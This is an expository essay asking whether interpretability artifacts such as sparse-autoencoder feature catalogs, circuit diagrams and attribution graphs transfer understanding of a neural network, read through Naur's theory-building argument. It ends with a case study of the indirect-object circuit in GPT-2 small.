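# Whether feature catalogs and circuit diagrams transfer understanding of a neural network

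## What interpretability researchers publish: feature catalogs, circuits and attribution graphs

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behavior by the computation inside it. Engineers choose a large language model's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine what the model does. Researchers work backwards from those numbers. Some publish a *feature catalog*, a list of the properties of text that a network seems to represent. Others publish a diagram of a *circuit*, the few internal parts said to produce one behavior, or an *attribution graph*, which traces the computation behind one answer to one prompt.

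People or AI agents who did not make a feature catalog, circuit diagram or attribution graph may have to work from it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals, such as controlling it more precisely. This definition yields two tests of such readers. In a *prediction test*, the reader has to predict what the model will do on new inputs. In an *editing test*, the reader has to change the model as intended. A reader who can redraw a diagram from memory but fails both tests does not understand the network in this sense.

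### The parts of a transformer

Most of these artifacts describe transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, each containing several *attention heads* and one *MLP block* (multilayer perceptron). An attention head moves information between positions in the text. For example, in "the cat slept because it was tired", a head might carry information about "cat" to the position of "it". The MLP block works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and converts the result back to a vector of the original length. Each number in the longer list is a *neuron*. *Activations* are the values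 these parts compute for a particular text, so they change with the input, while the model's weights stay fixed after training.

The layers add to the vector and do not overwrite it. Leaving out a normalization step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as two additions:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The running vector (the *residual stream*) at any depth therefore equals the initial token vector plus everything that heads and MLP blocks have added so far. Much of interpretability relies on this, because a researcher can subtract one contribution and observe the effect. The model then uses the final vector to compute a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit makes that token a more probable continuation.

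### Features and superposition

A catalog of neurons mostly fails to show what each neuron stands for, because many neurons respond strongly to several things with no evident connection, say legal prose, the names of fruit and closing brackets. Researchers call these neurons *polysemantic*. Sharkey and colleagues point out that attention heads are no better as units, and whole layers are too coarse.

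The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more properties than its vectors have dimensions by storing them along slightly overlapping directions. In a plane, only two directions can be perpendicular, and a third must overlap with at least one of them. A space of several thousand dimensions has room for far more directions that are almost perpendicular, and the interference stays tolerable because only a few of the properties appear in any one text. A neuron is a single axis of that space, and it responds to many unrelated properties because their directions have some component along that axis. Barez and colleagues call this a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons can arise even where features do not outnumber neurons, and the methods that separate features can return readable ones even where there is no superposition.

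A *feature* is a pattern in a network's internal activity that researchers take to represent one property of the input or output. In practice it is nearly always a direction, and the feature's strength is how far the activation vector extends along it. Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring that the feature's activation both predict the presence of the concept and causally affect the behavior associated with it. Under the looser definition, a catalog may list a direction that responds to passages about tax law although nobody has shown that the model uses that direction to answer questions about tax.

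### Sparse autoencoders

To find features in bulk, researchers train a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features out of a large dictionary. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give the standard form, an encoder followed by a decoder:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is an activation vector of n numbers. The encoder turns it into f(x), a list of M numbers with M much larger than n, one for each dictionary entry, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies every direction by its number in f(x) and adds up the results, which gives x̂, an approximation of x. Training adjusts the matrices and the constants b to lower the loss

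L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

in which ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared reconstruction error, ‖f(x)‖₀ counts the features in use, and λ is the price of using one more. Early SAEs penalized the sum of the feature values (an L1 penalty) instead of their count. The Alibaba team behind *Qwen-Scope* (2026) enforced sparsity more bluntly and kept only the 50 or 100 largest values at each token.

A toy case with two dimensions and three features shows how the loss can favor a sparse, slightly inaccurate reconstruction over an exact one. Let the feature directions be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), let the encoder measure how far x extends along each, and let σ set anything below 1.8 to zero. For x = (1.3, 1.6) the measurements are 1.3, 1.6 and 2.06, so f(x) = (0, 0, 2.06) and the reconstruction is 2.06 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.236, 1.648). The squared error is 0.0064, and with λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.1064. Using the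 other two features instead would reconstruct x exactly, as 1.3 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0, 1), but the loss would be 0.2 because two features would be active.

A catalog has no entry for the small part of an activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The same activation can also be described in more than one way, so the producer's choices of λ and dictionary size partly determine which features the catalog lists. For some layers, McDougall and colleagues published dictionaries in four sizes, from about 16,000 entries to about a million. They call the entries *latents* to distinguish what the SAE learned from the features that the model itself is supposed to have. Most of the literature uses "feature" for both.

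### What a catalog entry contains

An SAE by itself is a set of unlabeled directions. To make a feature catalog, researchers run a large body of text through the model and record where each feature *fires*, meaning its value is above zero. The standard entry has a short label, the passages on which the feature fired most strongly, and the tokens whose logits it raises or lowers most. Researchers find those tokens by multiplying the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into logits.

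Language models write most of the labels. Researchers show a model the passages that activate a feature most strongly and ask it to describe what they have in common. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) paraphrases the prompt as "what's the pattern in these text snippets?" The label is thus a second model's summary of a small and extreme sample, and researchers have to measure separately how well it predicts where the feature will fire.

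Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts feature catalogs, has an entry for feature 26475 in layer 15 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o mini generated the label, "numbers and references to scientific studies or measurements". Some of the tokens the feature promotes fit that label, such as ".abstract" and ".Reporting", but "Dün" and "OKIE" are also on the list. The tokens it suppresses include "Lauderdale" and "Moines". These lists are weak evidence of what the feature does, because all the listed effects are tiny and nearly equal, between 0.06 and 0.07 in size. A feature in the middle of a network may also affect the output mainly through later layers, which the calculation behind the lists leaves out. The entry gives the feature's density as 0.007 percent, or about 220 of the 3.1 million tokens in the site's sample of 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each.

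Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the first pages with this layout for its own SAEs. Callum McDougall rebuilt them as open software, which Neuronpedia then adopted. Neuronpedia's founders warned in *announcing neuronpedia as a platform to accelerate research* that the passages that activate a feature most strongly can mislead, so they let visitors enter their own text to see whether the feature fires on it.

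### Circuits, ablation, patching and faithfulness

A catalog lists parts one by one. A *circuit* is a subset of a network's parts and connections said to produce one behavior. Barez and colleagues define it as a subgraph of the model's computational graph, in which the nodes are attention heads, MLP blocks or features, and the edges are the flow of information between them. To find a circuit, a researcher typically collects prompts that call for the behavior, such as comparing two numbers, and searches for the smallest set of nodes that can still produce it.

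The search relies on interventions. In an *ablation*, the researcher removes a part's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average over many texts, and sees how the output changes. Using the average often disrupts the network less, since later layers may never have received a zero there in training. *Patching* replaces a part's activity with its activity on another input. For example, a researcher might have the model name the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, do the same for the Colosseum, then run the Eiffel Tower prompt again with one head's output copied from the Colosseum run. If the model's answer shifts from Paris towards Rome, that head carries information about which city to name. If the answer doesn't change, the head may still carry that information, because other parts of a network sometimes compensate for the one a researcher has disturbed (the hydra effect).

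*Faithfulness* is how closely a circuit run on its own reproduces the full model's behavior. "On its own" means that the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit. Definitions vary from paper to paper; a common one is

F(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

where m is a score for the behavior, averaged over the prompts, M is the full model, C is the circuit alone, and ∅ is the model with every part under study ablated. The score m is often the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. If the full model scores 3.5, the circuit 3.0 and the fully ablated model 0.5, then F = 2.5 / 3.0, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means that the circuit recovers the whole average effect. It may still go wrong on individual prompts, and F can exceed 1 if the researcher has left out parts that work against the behavior.

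A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on the prompts and the kind of ablation, so scores from two papers are comparable only if both papers use the same ones. The score doesn't measure whether anyone understands the circuit, because a program can search for a circuit and compute its faithfulness without anyone knowing what its attention heads do.

An attribution graph shows which features were active on one prompt and how strongly each one raised or lowered the activation of later features and the score of the output token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) computes these influences on a substitute model that is easier to interpret than the original. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

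### The public collections

Most readers meet these artifacts on Neuronpedia. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started the site in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 small, according to the site's blog, *The Residual Stream*. In October 2026 its home page offered more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and metadata. The site has grown beyond SAEs. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced pages for more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*. In November 2026 the site returned to neurons, its original subject, with 8.6 million from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations.

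Most of the SAEs come from a few large suites. The table's count for Gemma Scope 2 comes from *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026). That count includes *transcoders*, relatives of the SAE that imitate an MLP block's computation. The totals for Qwen-Scope are calculated by multiplying the numbers of layers, dictionary sizes and sparsity settings in its release list.

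| Suite | Producer and year | Models | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Google DeepMind, 2024 | Gemma 2 (2B and 9B, parts of 27B) | more than 400 SAEs in the main release |
| Llama Scope | OpenMOSS, Fudan University, 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 256 SAEs |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Google DeepMind, 2025 | Gemma 3, five sizes from 270M to 27B, base and chat versions | more than 64 million latents on Neuronpedia |
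| Qwen-Scope | Alibaba, 2026 | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | 544 SAEs, about 37 million features |

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (June 2026) introduced another suite. It covers the chat versions of the Qwen3 models, whereas Qwen-Scope mostly used the base versions, and it was trained on public text so that others could reproduce it.

The groups that release these suites want other researchers to use them. Google DeepMind (2025) presented Gemma Scope 2 as a way for the research community to debug unexpected behavior and audit AI agents. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team also wrote that it had deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs but hoped the community would find the release useful.

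A published SAE is not yet a readable catalog. Lin and Chanin's June 2026 list included three of the 544 SAEs in Qwen-Scope, with automatic labels. Coverage of Gemma Scope 2 is far wider but still incomplete. *Follow the Features* (2026), which uses SAE features to select training data, reports looking up its four most important features in Neuronpedia's Gemma Scope 2 catalog. Three had no recorded passages that could support or refute a label, and one of those three had no label either. Neuronpedia has a tool that writes missing labels, but the researchers considered its cost a notable barrier.

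## Naur's argument that documents cannot carry a program's theory

In *Programming as Theory Building*, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argued that the most important product of programming is the understanding programmers build up as they work, and that program text and documentation are secondary. He called this understanding a *theory*. Someone who has the theory of a program can explain it, justify its parts and respond well to requests to change it. Naur thought that no document could hold such a theory and that newcomers could not recover it from documents alone.

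The need to modify programs is central to Naur's argument. A program supports some activity in the world, such as paying wages, and has to change when that activity changes. Naur therefore counted modification as part of programming, and his evidence concerns who could and could not extend or repair a large program.

### The compiler and the monitoring system

Naur's main case is a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into machine instructions. Group A had written one that worked very well. Group B needed a compiler for a slightly larger language on a different computer, and decided to start from group A's. Under a contract, group B received the annotated program text, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice. Group B sent its proposals for adding the new parts of the language to group A for review. Several major proposals made no use of facilities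 that the compiler already had, although the documentation discussed them at length. Instead, group B wanted to add patches that, in Naur's telling, would have destroyed the power and simplicity of the design. Group A saw this instantly and could suggest simple solutions within the existing structure.

Group B did get its compiler. Other programmers in the same organization later took it over without guidance from group A. After about ten years, a member of group A found that the original structure was still visible, but that shapeless additions of many kinds had made it ineffective.

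The other case is a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production, which the producer adapted for each customer. The producer's installers and fault-finders had worked on it full time for several years, starting while it was still being designed. They diagnosed faults almost entirely from what they already knew and the annotated program text, and could not think of any further documentation that would help. The programmers who ran the system at particular sites had the documentation and full guidance from the producer's staff. They still regularly had problems, which the fault-finders traced to a poor understanding of the existing documents and easily resolved.

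Naur's two cases come from his own experience or from people directly involved, and neither isolates the effect of the documents. Group A had written a compiler for nearly the same language, so it had more practice as well as inside knowledge. The fault-finders had years of full-time experience, and they too relied on the program text. Later in the essay, Naur objects that nobody has tested programming methods in controlled experiments, an objection that also applies to his own cases. Still, the compiler case shows that readers can have the relevant facts and a strong motive to use them, yet not see that those facts apply to their problem.

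Naur's compiler case also shows that a change can work and still be a bad one. Naur notes that programmers can usually make a given modification in many ways, all of them correct if judged only by what the program then does. Some of these extend the design naturally, while others are foreign to it and make the next change harder. Someone who checked only whether group B's patches compiled the new language correctly might well have approved them.

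### Having a theory

Naur takes his sense of the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case. A good juggler may be unable to say how high to throw each ball, and someone who has memorized every true statement about juggling might still drop them all. Having a theory involves both kinds of knowledge. In Naur's summary, a person with a theory can do certain things intelligently and can also explain them, answer questions about them and argue about them.

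A person may be able to recite a theory without having it. Ryle's example is geometry, where mastering Euclid's theorems means being able to cite them and also to solve new problems with them, answer objections to them and work out the dimensions of fields. Naur makes the same point with Newton's mechanics. Besides knowing that force equals mass times acceleration, one must see that the law applies to both pendulums and planets, and recognize other cases of the same kind.

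Naur then argues that nobody could write this recognition down as rules. People recognize faces, tunes and the taste of a wine without being able to give criteria for the resemblance, and he holds that none are available. He also repeats Ryle's general argument about rules. A person can follow a rule well or badly, and if following it well meant following further rules, those would need rules of their own, and so on without end.

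Software can now recognize faces, although no programmer wrote down what makes two photographs show the same person. Engineers trained a network on examples, and the result is a file of numbers that anyone can copy. This supports Naur's claim that resemblances such as those between faces are very hard to state as rules, but it weakens his inference from that claim to the conclusion that a program's theory is inseparable from human beings. The example doesn't help people who write documentation, because nobody learns to recognize a face by reading the numbers.

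Naur names three abilities in which the programmer's knowledge goes beyond the documents:

1. The programmer can explain how the program relates to the world. For each part of the text, the programmer can say what it corresponds to in the activity the program serves, and for each aspect of that activity, where the program deals with it or why it leaves it out.
2. The programmer can justify each part, that is, say why it is as it is. The justification may cite design rules or comparisons with alternatives, but somebody had to judge that those rules were relevant, and that judgment rests on the programmer's direct knowledge.
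3. The programmer can respond constructively to a demand for change. This requires seeing how the new demand resembles what the program can already do, which is what group B failed to see.

### Whether documents can revive a program

On this view, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs. People notice the death when nobody can respond intelligently to a demand for change. Revival means that a new team rebuilds the theory. Naur calls revival from documentation alone "strictly impossible", yet a few lines later he calls it "at best costly" and warns that the revived theory may differ from the original and may conflict with the program text. The two remarks are consistent if he means that newcomers cannot recover the original theory from documents but can, with much effort, build some theory of the program. He advises against attempting revival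 and would rather have the new team discard the program text and solve the problem afresh. To keep a program alive, newcomers have to work closely with people who already have its theory, much as a music student learns an instrument by playing under supervision.

Donald Knuth, who wrote the typesetting program TeX, agreed that programming is theory building but called the claim that revival is impossible an "unproved assertion", in a passage Miller quotes in *Defending the Incommunicability of Programs*. He believed that improved documentation could communicate everything people need to maintain and modify a program. He had in mind the method described in *Literate Programming* (Knuth, 1992), in which the author combines a programming language with a documentation language to write the program as a piece of literature for human readers.

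TeX is an obvious test of this, and its record is mixed. Knuth (1989), in *The Errors of TEX*, reviews the 865 errors and improvements he had logged by September 1988. By then other people had made hundreds of implementations of TeX. He had published a deliberately nasty test program, TRIP, which exercised almost all of the code and caught extremely subtle bugs in those implementations, so a stranger could find a mistake without asking him. But moving a program to a new machine is easier than redesigning it, because the right output is already settled. Users kept suggesting extensions, and Knuth rejected all those that did not fit his conception of TeX. He thought this had perhaps saved TeX from becoming a patchwork of loosely connected ideas, which is roughly what happened to group B's compiler. Knuth was still in charge of TeX in those years, so its success does not show whether strangers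 could have maintained it from the text alone.

Knuth's log also gives reason to doubt Naur's assumption that the people who built a program have a sound theory of it. Knuth blames his most serious errors on misunderstanding how the whole system fitted together. He once made TeX cancel a redundant pair of instructions whenever the last byte it had written was 141, the code for one of them. He had overlooked that 141 could also be part of another instruction's data. If a program's author can be wrong about it, a comparison between author and reader should test what both understand.

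### From "no text is the theory" to "no text can teach it"

Miller, a programmer and essayist, defends the claim that Knuth rejected. Having a theory, he argues, is knowing how to do things, such as changing the program. No statement or application of a theory is the theory itself. Hence no documentation can fully capture a program's theory, and neither can a video or any other medium. Set out in steps, the argument that would be needed against Knuth is this:

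1. To have the theory of a program is to be able to do certain things with it.
2. No document is an ability.
3. So no document is the theory of a program.
4. So no document can give its reader the theory of a program.

Step 3 follows from the first two, and Knuth could accept it. Step 4 does not follow without the further premise that an ability can only come from something that is itself that ability, and this premise is false. A reader who works through a geometry textbook alone may learn to solve problems that are not in it. The textbook has helped to produce a theory that it does not contain. In a passage that Miller quotes, Ryle describes teaching as preparing someone for a variety of tasks, and that description does not exclude teaching by text.

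The missing premise would also rule out passing on a theory through a colleague's advice. Group A's advice to group B consisted of words, which are no more an ability than documentation is. Yet Naur credits the advice with rescuing the design, and he recommends close contact with the original team as the way to pass on a theory. If a colleague's words can do this, the reason documents can't must be some difference between documents and colleagues.

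One such difference is that a colleague can respond to what the learner has just tried. The compiler's documentation described the facilities that group B needed, but it was written before anyone knew what group B would propose. Group A could look at a proposal and say which facility it should have used. This is a good reason to expect documents to do worse than advice, but it doesn't show that they must fail. How badly they do will depend on the documents. Worked examples of past changes might help, and so might a test like TRIP that lets readers discover their own mistakes.

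Similarly, Ryle's argument about rules shows that no set of instructions is enough for a reader who lacks the skill to apply them, but many readers already have some of that skill. A manual that is useless to a novice may be all that an experienced engineer needs. Miller concludes that programmers cannot communicate a theory *in full*, so they may still be able to communicate much of it. Philosophy alone will not settle how much of the theory a particular document conveys to a particular reader, so this has to be tested.

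*Knowledge as Code* (2026) claims the opposite of Naur. It argues that an AI coding agent starts each session with no memory of the last, so the program's theory has to be stored outside the agent, mainly in the code, where others can also inspect it and run it. But this shows only that such agents need the code to carry the theory, not that it does. The test would be whether an agent that starts from the text alone makes the kind of changes group A would have approved. An agent that did so regularly would be a counterexample to the claim that a theory is inseparable from human beings.

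### A program that nobody wrote

A search of arXiv found no work that applies Naur's essay to interpretability. Applying it is therefore an inference, and an obvious obstacle is that nobody wrote the computation inside a language model the way people wrote the compiler. Sharkey and colleagues observe that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms that training produces. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) likewise write in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that engineers grow neural networks rather than build them.

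Engineers have a theory, in Naur's sense, of the training code. They can explain why it uses one optimizer and not another, and they can change it sensibly. But *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) calls our understanding of a trained network's properties massively shallower than our understanding of the code that trained it, even though researchers can compute and inspect any aspect of the network's internal representations. Since 2019 researchers have described features and circuits in many networks, so the gap has probably narrowed, but engineers still can't work out from their knowledge of the training code which algorithm a network has learned.

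A new network thus starts out in the condition Naur calls death. People use it and get useful results, but no team can say how its parts produce them. No team ever had a theory of it, so there is none to revive. Interpretability researchers have to build a theory to fit an existing text, the task Naur thought most unpleasant. His preferred alternative, discarding the text and starting again, is of little use to them because nobody knows how to write a capable language model by hand, and training another one produces another network that nobody understands.

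This makes the interpreter's task easier in one respect and harder in another. It is easier because an explanation only has to be true to the network, not to what a programmer had in mind. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation *explanatorily faithful* to a model if the intermediate values it gives at each stage closely match the model's actual activations on some set of inputs. Matching outputs are not enough. One can multiply 12 by 15 as 120 + 60, splitting the 15, or as 150 + 30, splitting the 12. Both give 180, but an explanation in terms of 120 and 60 would misdescribe a system that computed 150 and 30.

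A neural network is a harder case than Naur's compiler because there may be no theory for a person to find. Somebody understood the compiler well enough to write it, but we have to assume that people can understand what training produced in a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They describe it as a conjecture and argue that mechanistic interpretability is hopeless without it. If a reader learns little from a circuit diagram, the diagram may have failed to convey what its producer understood, the producer may have understood little, or the behavior may have no compact explanation.

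The theory at stake, then, is the interpreter's. It includes what the producer of an artifact understands about the network and why they made the artifact as they did, such as why they chose certain prompts or a dictionary size, or stopped adding heads to a circuit when they did. People made those choices, so Naur's worry about lost reasons applies to them directly, and skilled researchers may know more about their methods than they can write down.

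Naur's three abilities do not apply equally well to neural networks, but the ability to explain applies well. An interpreter can say what property of the text an attention head responds to and what the head contributes to the answer, though not what a programmer meant by it. Naur wanted explanation to work in both directions, from the program text to the world and from the world to the text, and interpretability has methods for both. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish *reverse engineering*, which starts from a network's components and looks for their roles, from *concept-based interpretability*, which starts from a concept and looks for the components that represent it.

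Only part of the ability to justify a program carries over to neural networks. Group A could say why it had preferred its solution to others for every part of the compiler. Training sets a network's weights without anyone choosing among solutions, and the answer "because it lowered the training error" fits every part equally well. An interpreter can justify a part as a biologist justifies the heart, by saying what it does for the whole and what goes wrong without it. This doesn't explain why the part has its particular form rather than another that would have worked as well. The producers of a catalog or diagram can fully justify only the catalog or diagram itself, including the decision to leave a head out of a circuit.

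The ability to respond to a demand for change carries over best to neural networks, because people want to change what models do and can see whether they have succeeded. A reader of a feature catalog who wants a model to stop giving tax advice has to judge which of the listed features matter for that request, much as group B had to judge which facilities of the compiler to use. Naur judged a modification by whether it suited the program's design. A network has no design in that sense, and the closest equivalent is specificity, or how far a change affects the intended task and spares others. By that standard, a patch that stops the tax advice but also ruins the model's arithmetic is a bad one.

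### Testing a reader with and without the artifact

Prediction is not on Naur's list, because programmers can usually run a program and see what it does. People can run a network too, but not on every input it will meet, so they need to know what it will do in cases they have not tried. Sharkey and colleagues include prediction in their definition of understanding, but they require the success to come from *knowledge of the mechanisms*. A person who predicts a model well after months of chatting with it does not meet this definition.

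Ayonrinde and Jaburi also connect explanation to prediction, but by a different argument. They describe an explanation as a compression of many observations, from which a person could reproduce the old observations or predict new ones. They add that compression isn't sufficient, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. A good explanation, in their view, communicates understanding that generalizes. A prediction test must therefore use inputs that the artifact does not display. Otherwise a reader could pass by remembering the examples.

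Barez and colleagues turn both tests into measurements. For prediction, experimenters show people an explanation of a model's components and ask what the model will do on held-out inputs, and they put the same question to people without the explanation. The score is

explanation utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

where P is the share of predictions that are right. For editing, people propose fixes for a model's errors, and the score is the corresponding difference:

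debugging utility = P(error fixed | with explanation) − P(error fixed | no explanation)

Suppose a model refuses 70 of 100 test requests, and readers with a feature catalog correctly predict its response to 78. Always guessing "refuse" would get 70 right, so 70 is a better baseline than the 50 expected from coin tosses. If readers without the catalog get 74 after trying a few requests of their own on the model, the catalog has added 4 points. The group without the catalog must have everything else the other group has, including time and access to the model. In an editing test, it should also be allowed to use ordinary methods, such as rewriting the prompt or training the model further on examples of the desired behavior.

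An editing test also needs to measure side effects, because otherwise group B's patches would have passed it. Barez and colleagues define the specificity of an intervention as the size of its effect on the target behavior divided by the sum of its effects on the target and on a set of control behaviors. If an edit changes the target score by 0.6 and two control scores by 0.1 each, its specificity is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The ratio does not show whether the edit was strong enough, since changes of 0.06, 0.01 and 0.01 give the same value. It also depends on the choice of controls and excludes damage to unmeasured behaviors.

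Such studies are expensive, and Barez and colleagues warn that expertise can distort the results. An explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may be opaque to a doctor, or the reverse. Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and hold that the best explanation always depends on the interpreter's existing concepts and goals. A prediction score therefore depends on the kind of reader tested as well as on the artifact. A diagram that only experienced circuit researchers can use may still transfer understanding, but only to people who already have much of the skill.

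Subtracting a baseline measured without the diagram also works when the readers are AI agents. Naur and Miller held that only human beings can have theories, but someone who has a theory in Ryle's sense shows it by what they can do, and an agent can take the same prediction and editing tests as a person. The baseline needs more care with agents, because a published circuit may be in an agent's training data, and withholding the diagram may then not remove the agent's access to its contents.

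Neither score distinguishes an artifact that conveys its producer's understanding badly from one whose producer had little understanding to convey. Telling them apart requires testing the producer too. If the producer predicts the model well and readers do not, the understanding has failed to transfer, as it did between group A and group B. If the producer does no better than the readers, better documentation of the same findings is unlikely to help. Whether readers could ask the producer questions also matters, since group B would have built a worse compiler without group A's advice.

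## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small and its later users

GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this answer to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Mary is the indirect object of the second clause, so they called the task indirect object identification. Other groups have since tested the circuit on new sentences, looked for it in a larger model and reinterpreted some of its heads. Their work shows how much readers could learn from the published diagram and how much they had to find out for themselves.

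Wang and colleagues summarize what the circuit does as a three-step algorithm:

1. Find all the names so far (John, Mary, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

### How the heads select "Mary"

At each position in the text, an attention head gives a weight to that position and every earlier one, and the weights add up to 1. The head *attends* to the positions with large weights and copies information mainly from them. A vector called the *query*, computed at the current position, determines what kinds of positions get large weights.

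The circuit begins at the second "John", where *duplicate-token heads* attend to the first "John" and record that the name is a repeat and where it first appeared. *Induction heads* produce much the same signal indirectly. *Previous-token heads* in earlier layers copy information about the first "John" to the word after it, and the induction heads read it there.

The remaining steps happen at the last word, "to". Four *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John", collect the signal and alter the queries of three *name-mover heads*. Name-mover heads raise the logit of whichever name they attend to, and the altered queries steer them away from John, so they attend mostly to Mary. Two *negative name-mover heads* lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues guessed that this hedging helps the model avoid heavy penalties for confident mistakes.

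The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the output with a refinement of patching called *path patching*. They replaced one head's output with the same head's output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but let the change affect only a chosen destination, such as the name movers' queries. This separates a head's direct influence on that destination from its influence through other heads.

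They could also reverse the model's answer. The S-inhibition heads pass on two signals, one about the position of the first "John" and one about the name itself. By patching in outputs from altered sentences, Wang and colleagues reversed or scrambled each signal separately, and the resulting logit differences (Mary's logit minus John's) roughly fit the formula

logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

where p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or reversed name signal. With both signals reversed the formula gives −3.30. The measured value was −3.16, so the model now favored John almost as strongly as it had favored Mary. For this behavior, the producers could predict and control the model quite well.

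To the researchers' surprise, removing all three name-mover heads at once reduced the logit difference by only 5 percent, because other heads took over their role. They added eight of these to the diagram as *backup name-mover heads*, although only four closely resembled the originals and the cutoff was arbitrary.

### The producers' own tests

Over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the full model's logit difference averaged 3.56, and it preferred the right name 99.3 percent of the time. To run the circuit on its own, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages over sentences that had the same template but three different names. These averages keep the grammar of the sentence and lose the information about which name is repeated. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 lower than the model's, a gap of 13 percent, so its faithfulness was 87 percent. (They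 divided one logit difference by the other without subtracting a baseline.)

The MLP blocks kept running throughout. Removing any single one after the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first made the model fail. The diagram therefore covers only the attention heads' part of the computation.

Faithfulness cannot detect a missing duplicate. Suppose a model solves a task with two identical mechanisms in parallel, and a researcher finds only one. The circuit will look faithful, but if the researcher removes that mechanism from both circuit and model, the circuit fails and the model still works. Wang and colleagues therefore required *completeness*: for any set of heads K within the circuit, removing K should leave the circuit C and the model M with similar scores. With F for the average logit difference, the incompleteness score is

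|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

This score was small when the researchers chose K, the set of heads to remove, at random or made it a whole class of heads. When they searched for the K with the highest score, it reached 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's original logit difference. The high-scoring sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not interpret most of them. So removing some combinations of heads would affect the model very differently from what the circuit suggests.

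Their third criterion, *minimality*, requires every head in the circuit to affect its performance. For each head, they found a set of other heads to remove first, so that removing the head then changed the score by at least 1 percent of the original logit difference. This threshold is low, and some of the 26 heads contribute little.

A smaller circuit without the negative and backup heads had a gap of only 0.1, making it more faithful than the published one. But it did much worse when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads.

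### Sentences that repeat both names

The written algorithm can be tested by inserting "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink. Both names now occur twice, so step 2 removes both and step 3 has nothing to output.

Wang and colleagues tested sentences of this kind themselves. The logit difference dropped from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4 percent of the time instead of 0.7 percent. When the extra sentence repeated John instead of Mary, the error rate was only 0.4 percent, so the added length did not cause the errors. They had used their understanding of the circuit to predict a weakness, although they conceded that someone could have found these examples without it, with enough effort. They also noted that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" too, which their analysis did not cover.

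Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, none of whom were among the original researchers, studied the question in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They ran both the circuit and the model on such sentences, and added a version with three mentions of Mary. The table gives the logit differences.

| Sentence | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added edges |
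|---|---|---|---|
| John twice, Mary once | 3.48 | 3.12 | not needed |
| John twice, Mary twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| John twice, Mary three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The model did worse on the new sentences but still favored Mary. A logit difference of 2.12 corresponds to odds of about eight to one for Mary over John. The circuit's performance hardly dropped, and with three mentions of Mary its logit difference was more than two and a half times the model's. A reader would have underestimated the model by trusting the written algorithm and overestimated it by running the circuit.

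Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to the way researchers test circuits. In the original diagram, only the second "John" has a path into the duplicate-token heads, because John is the only name repeated in the original sentences. Researchers testing the circuit therefore average out the paths from the second "Mary", so the duplicate-token heads receive no usable information about Mary's repetition. They detect only John's repetition, the S-inhibition heads suppress John, and the name movers output Mary. Nainani and colleagues call this *S2 hacking*, after the label for the subject's second mention.

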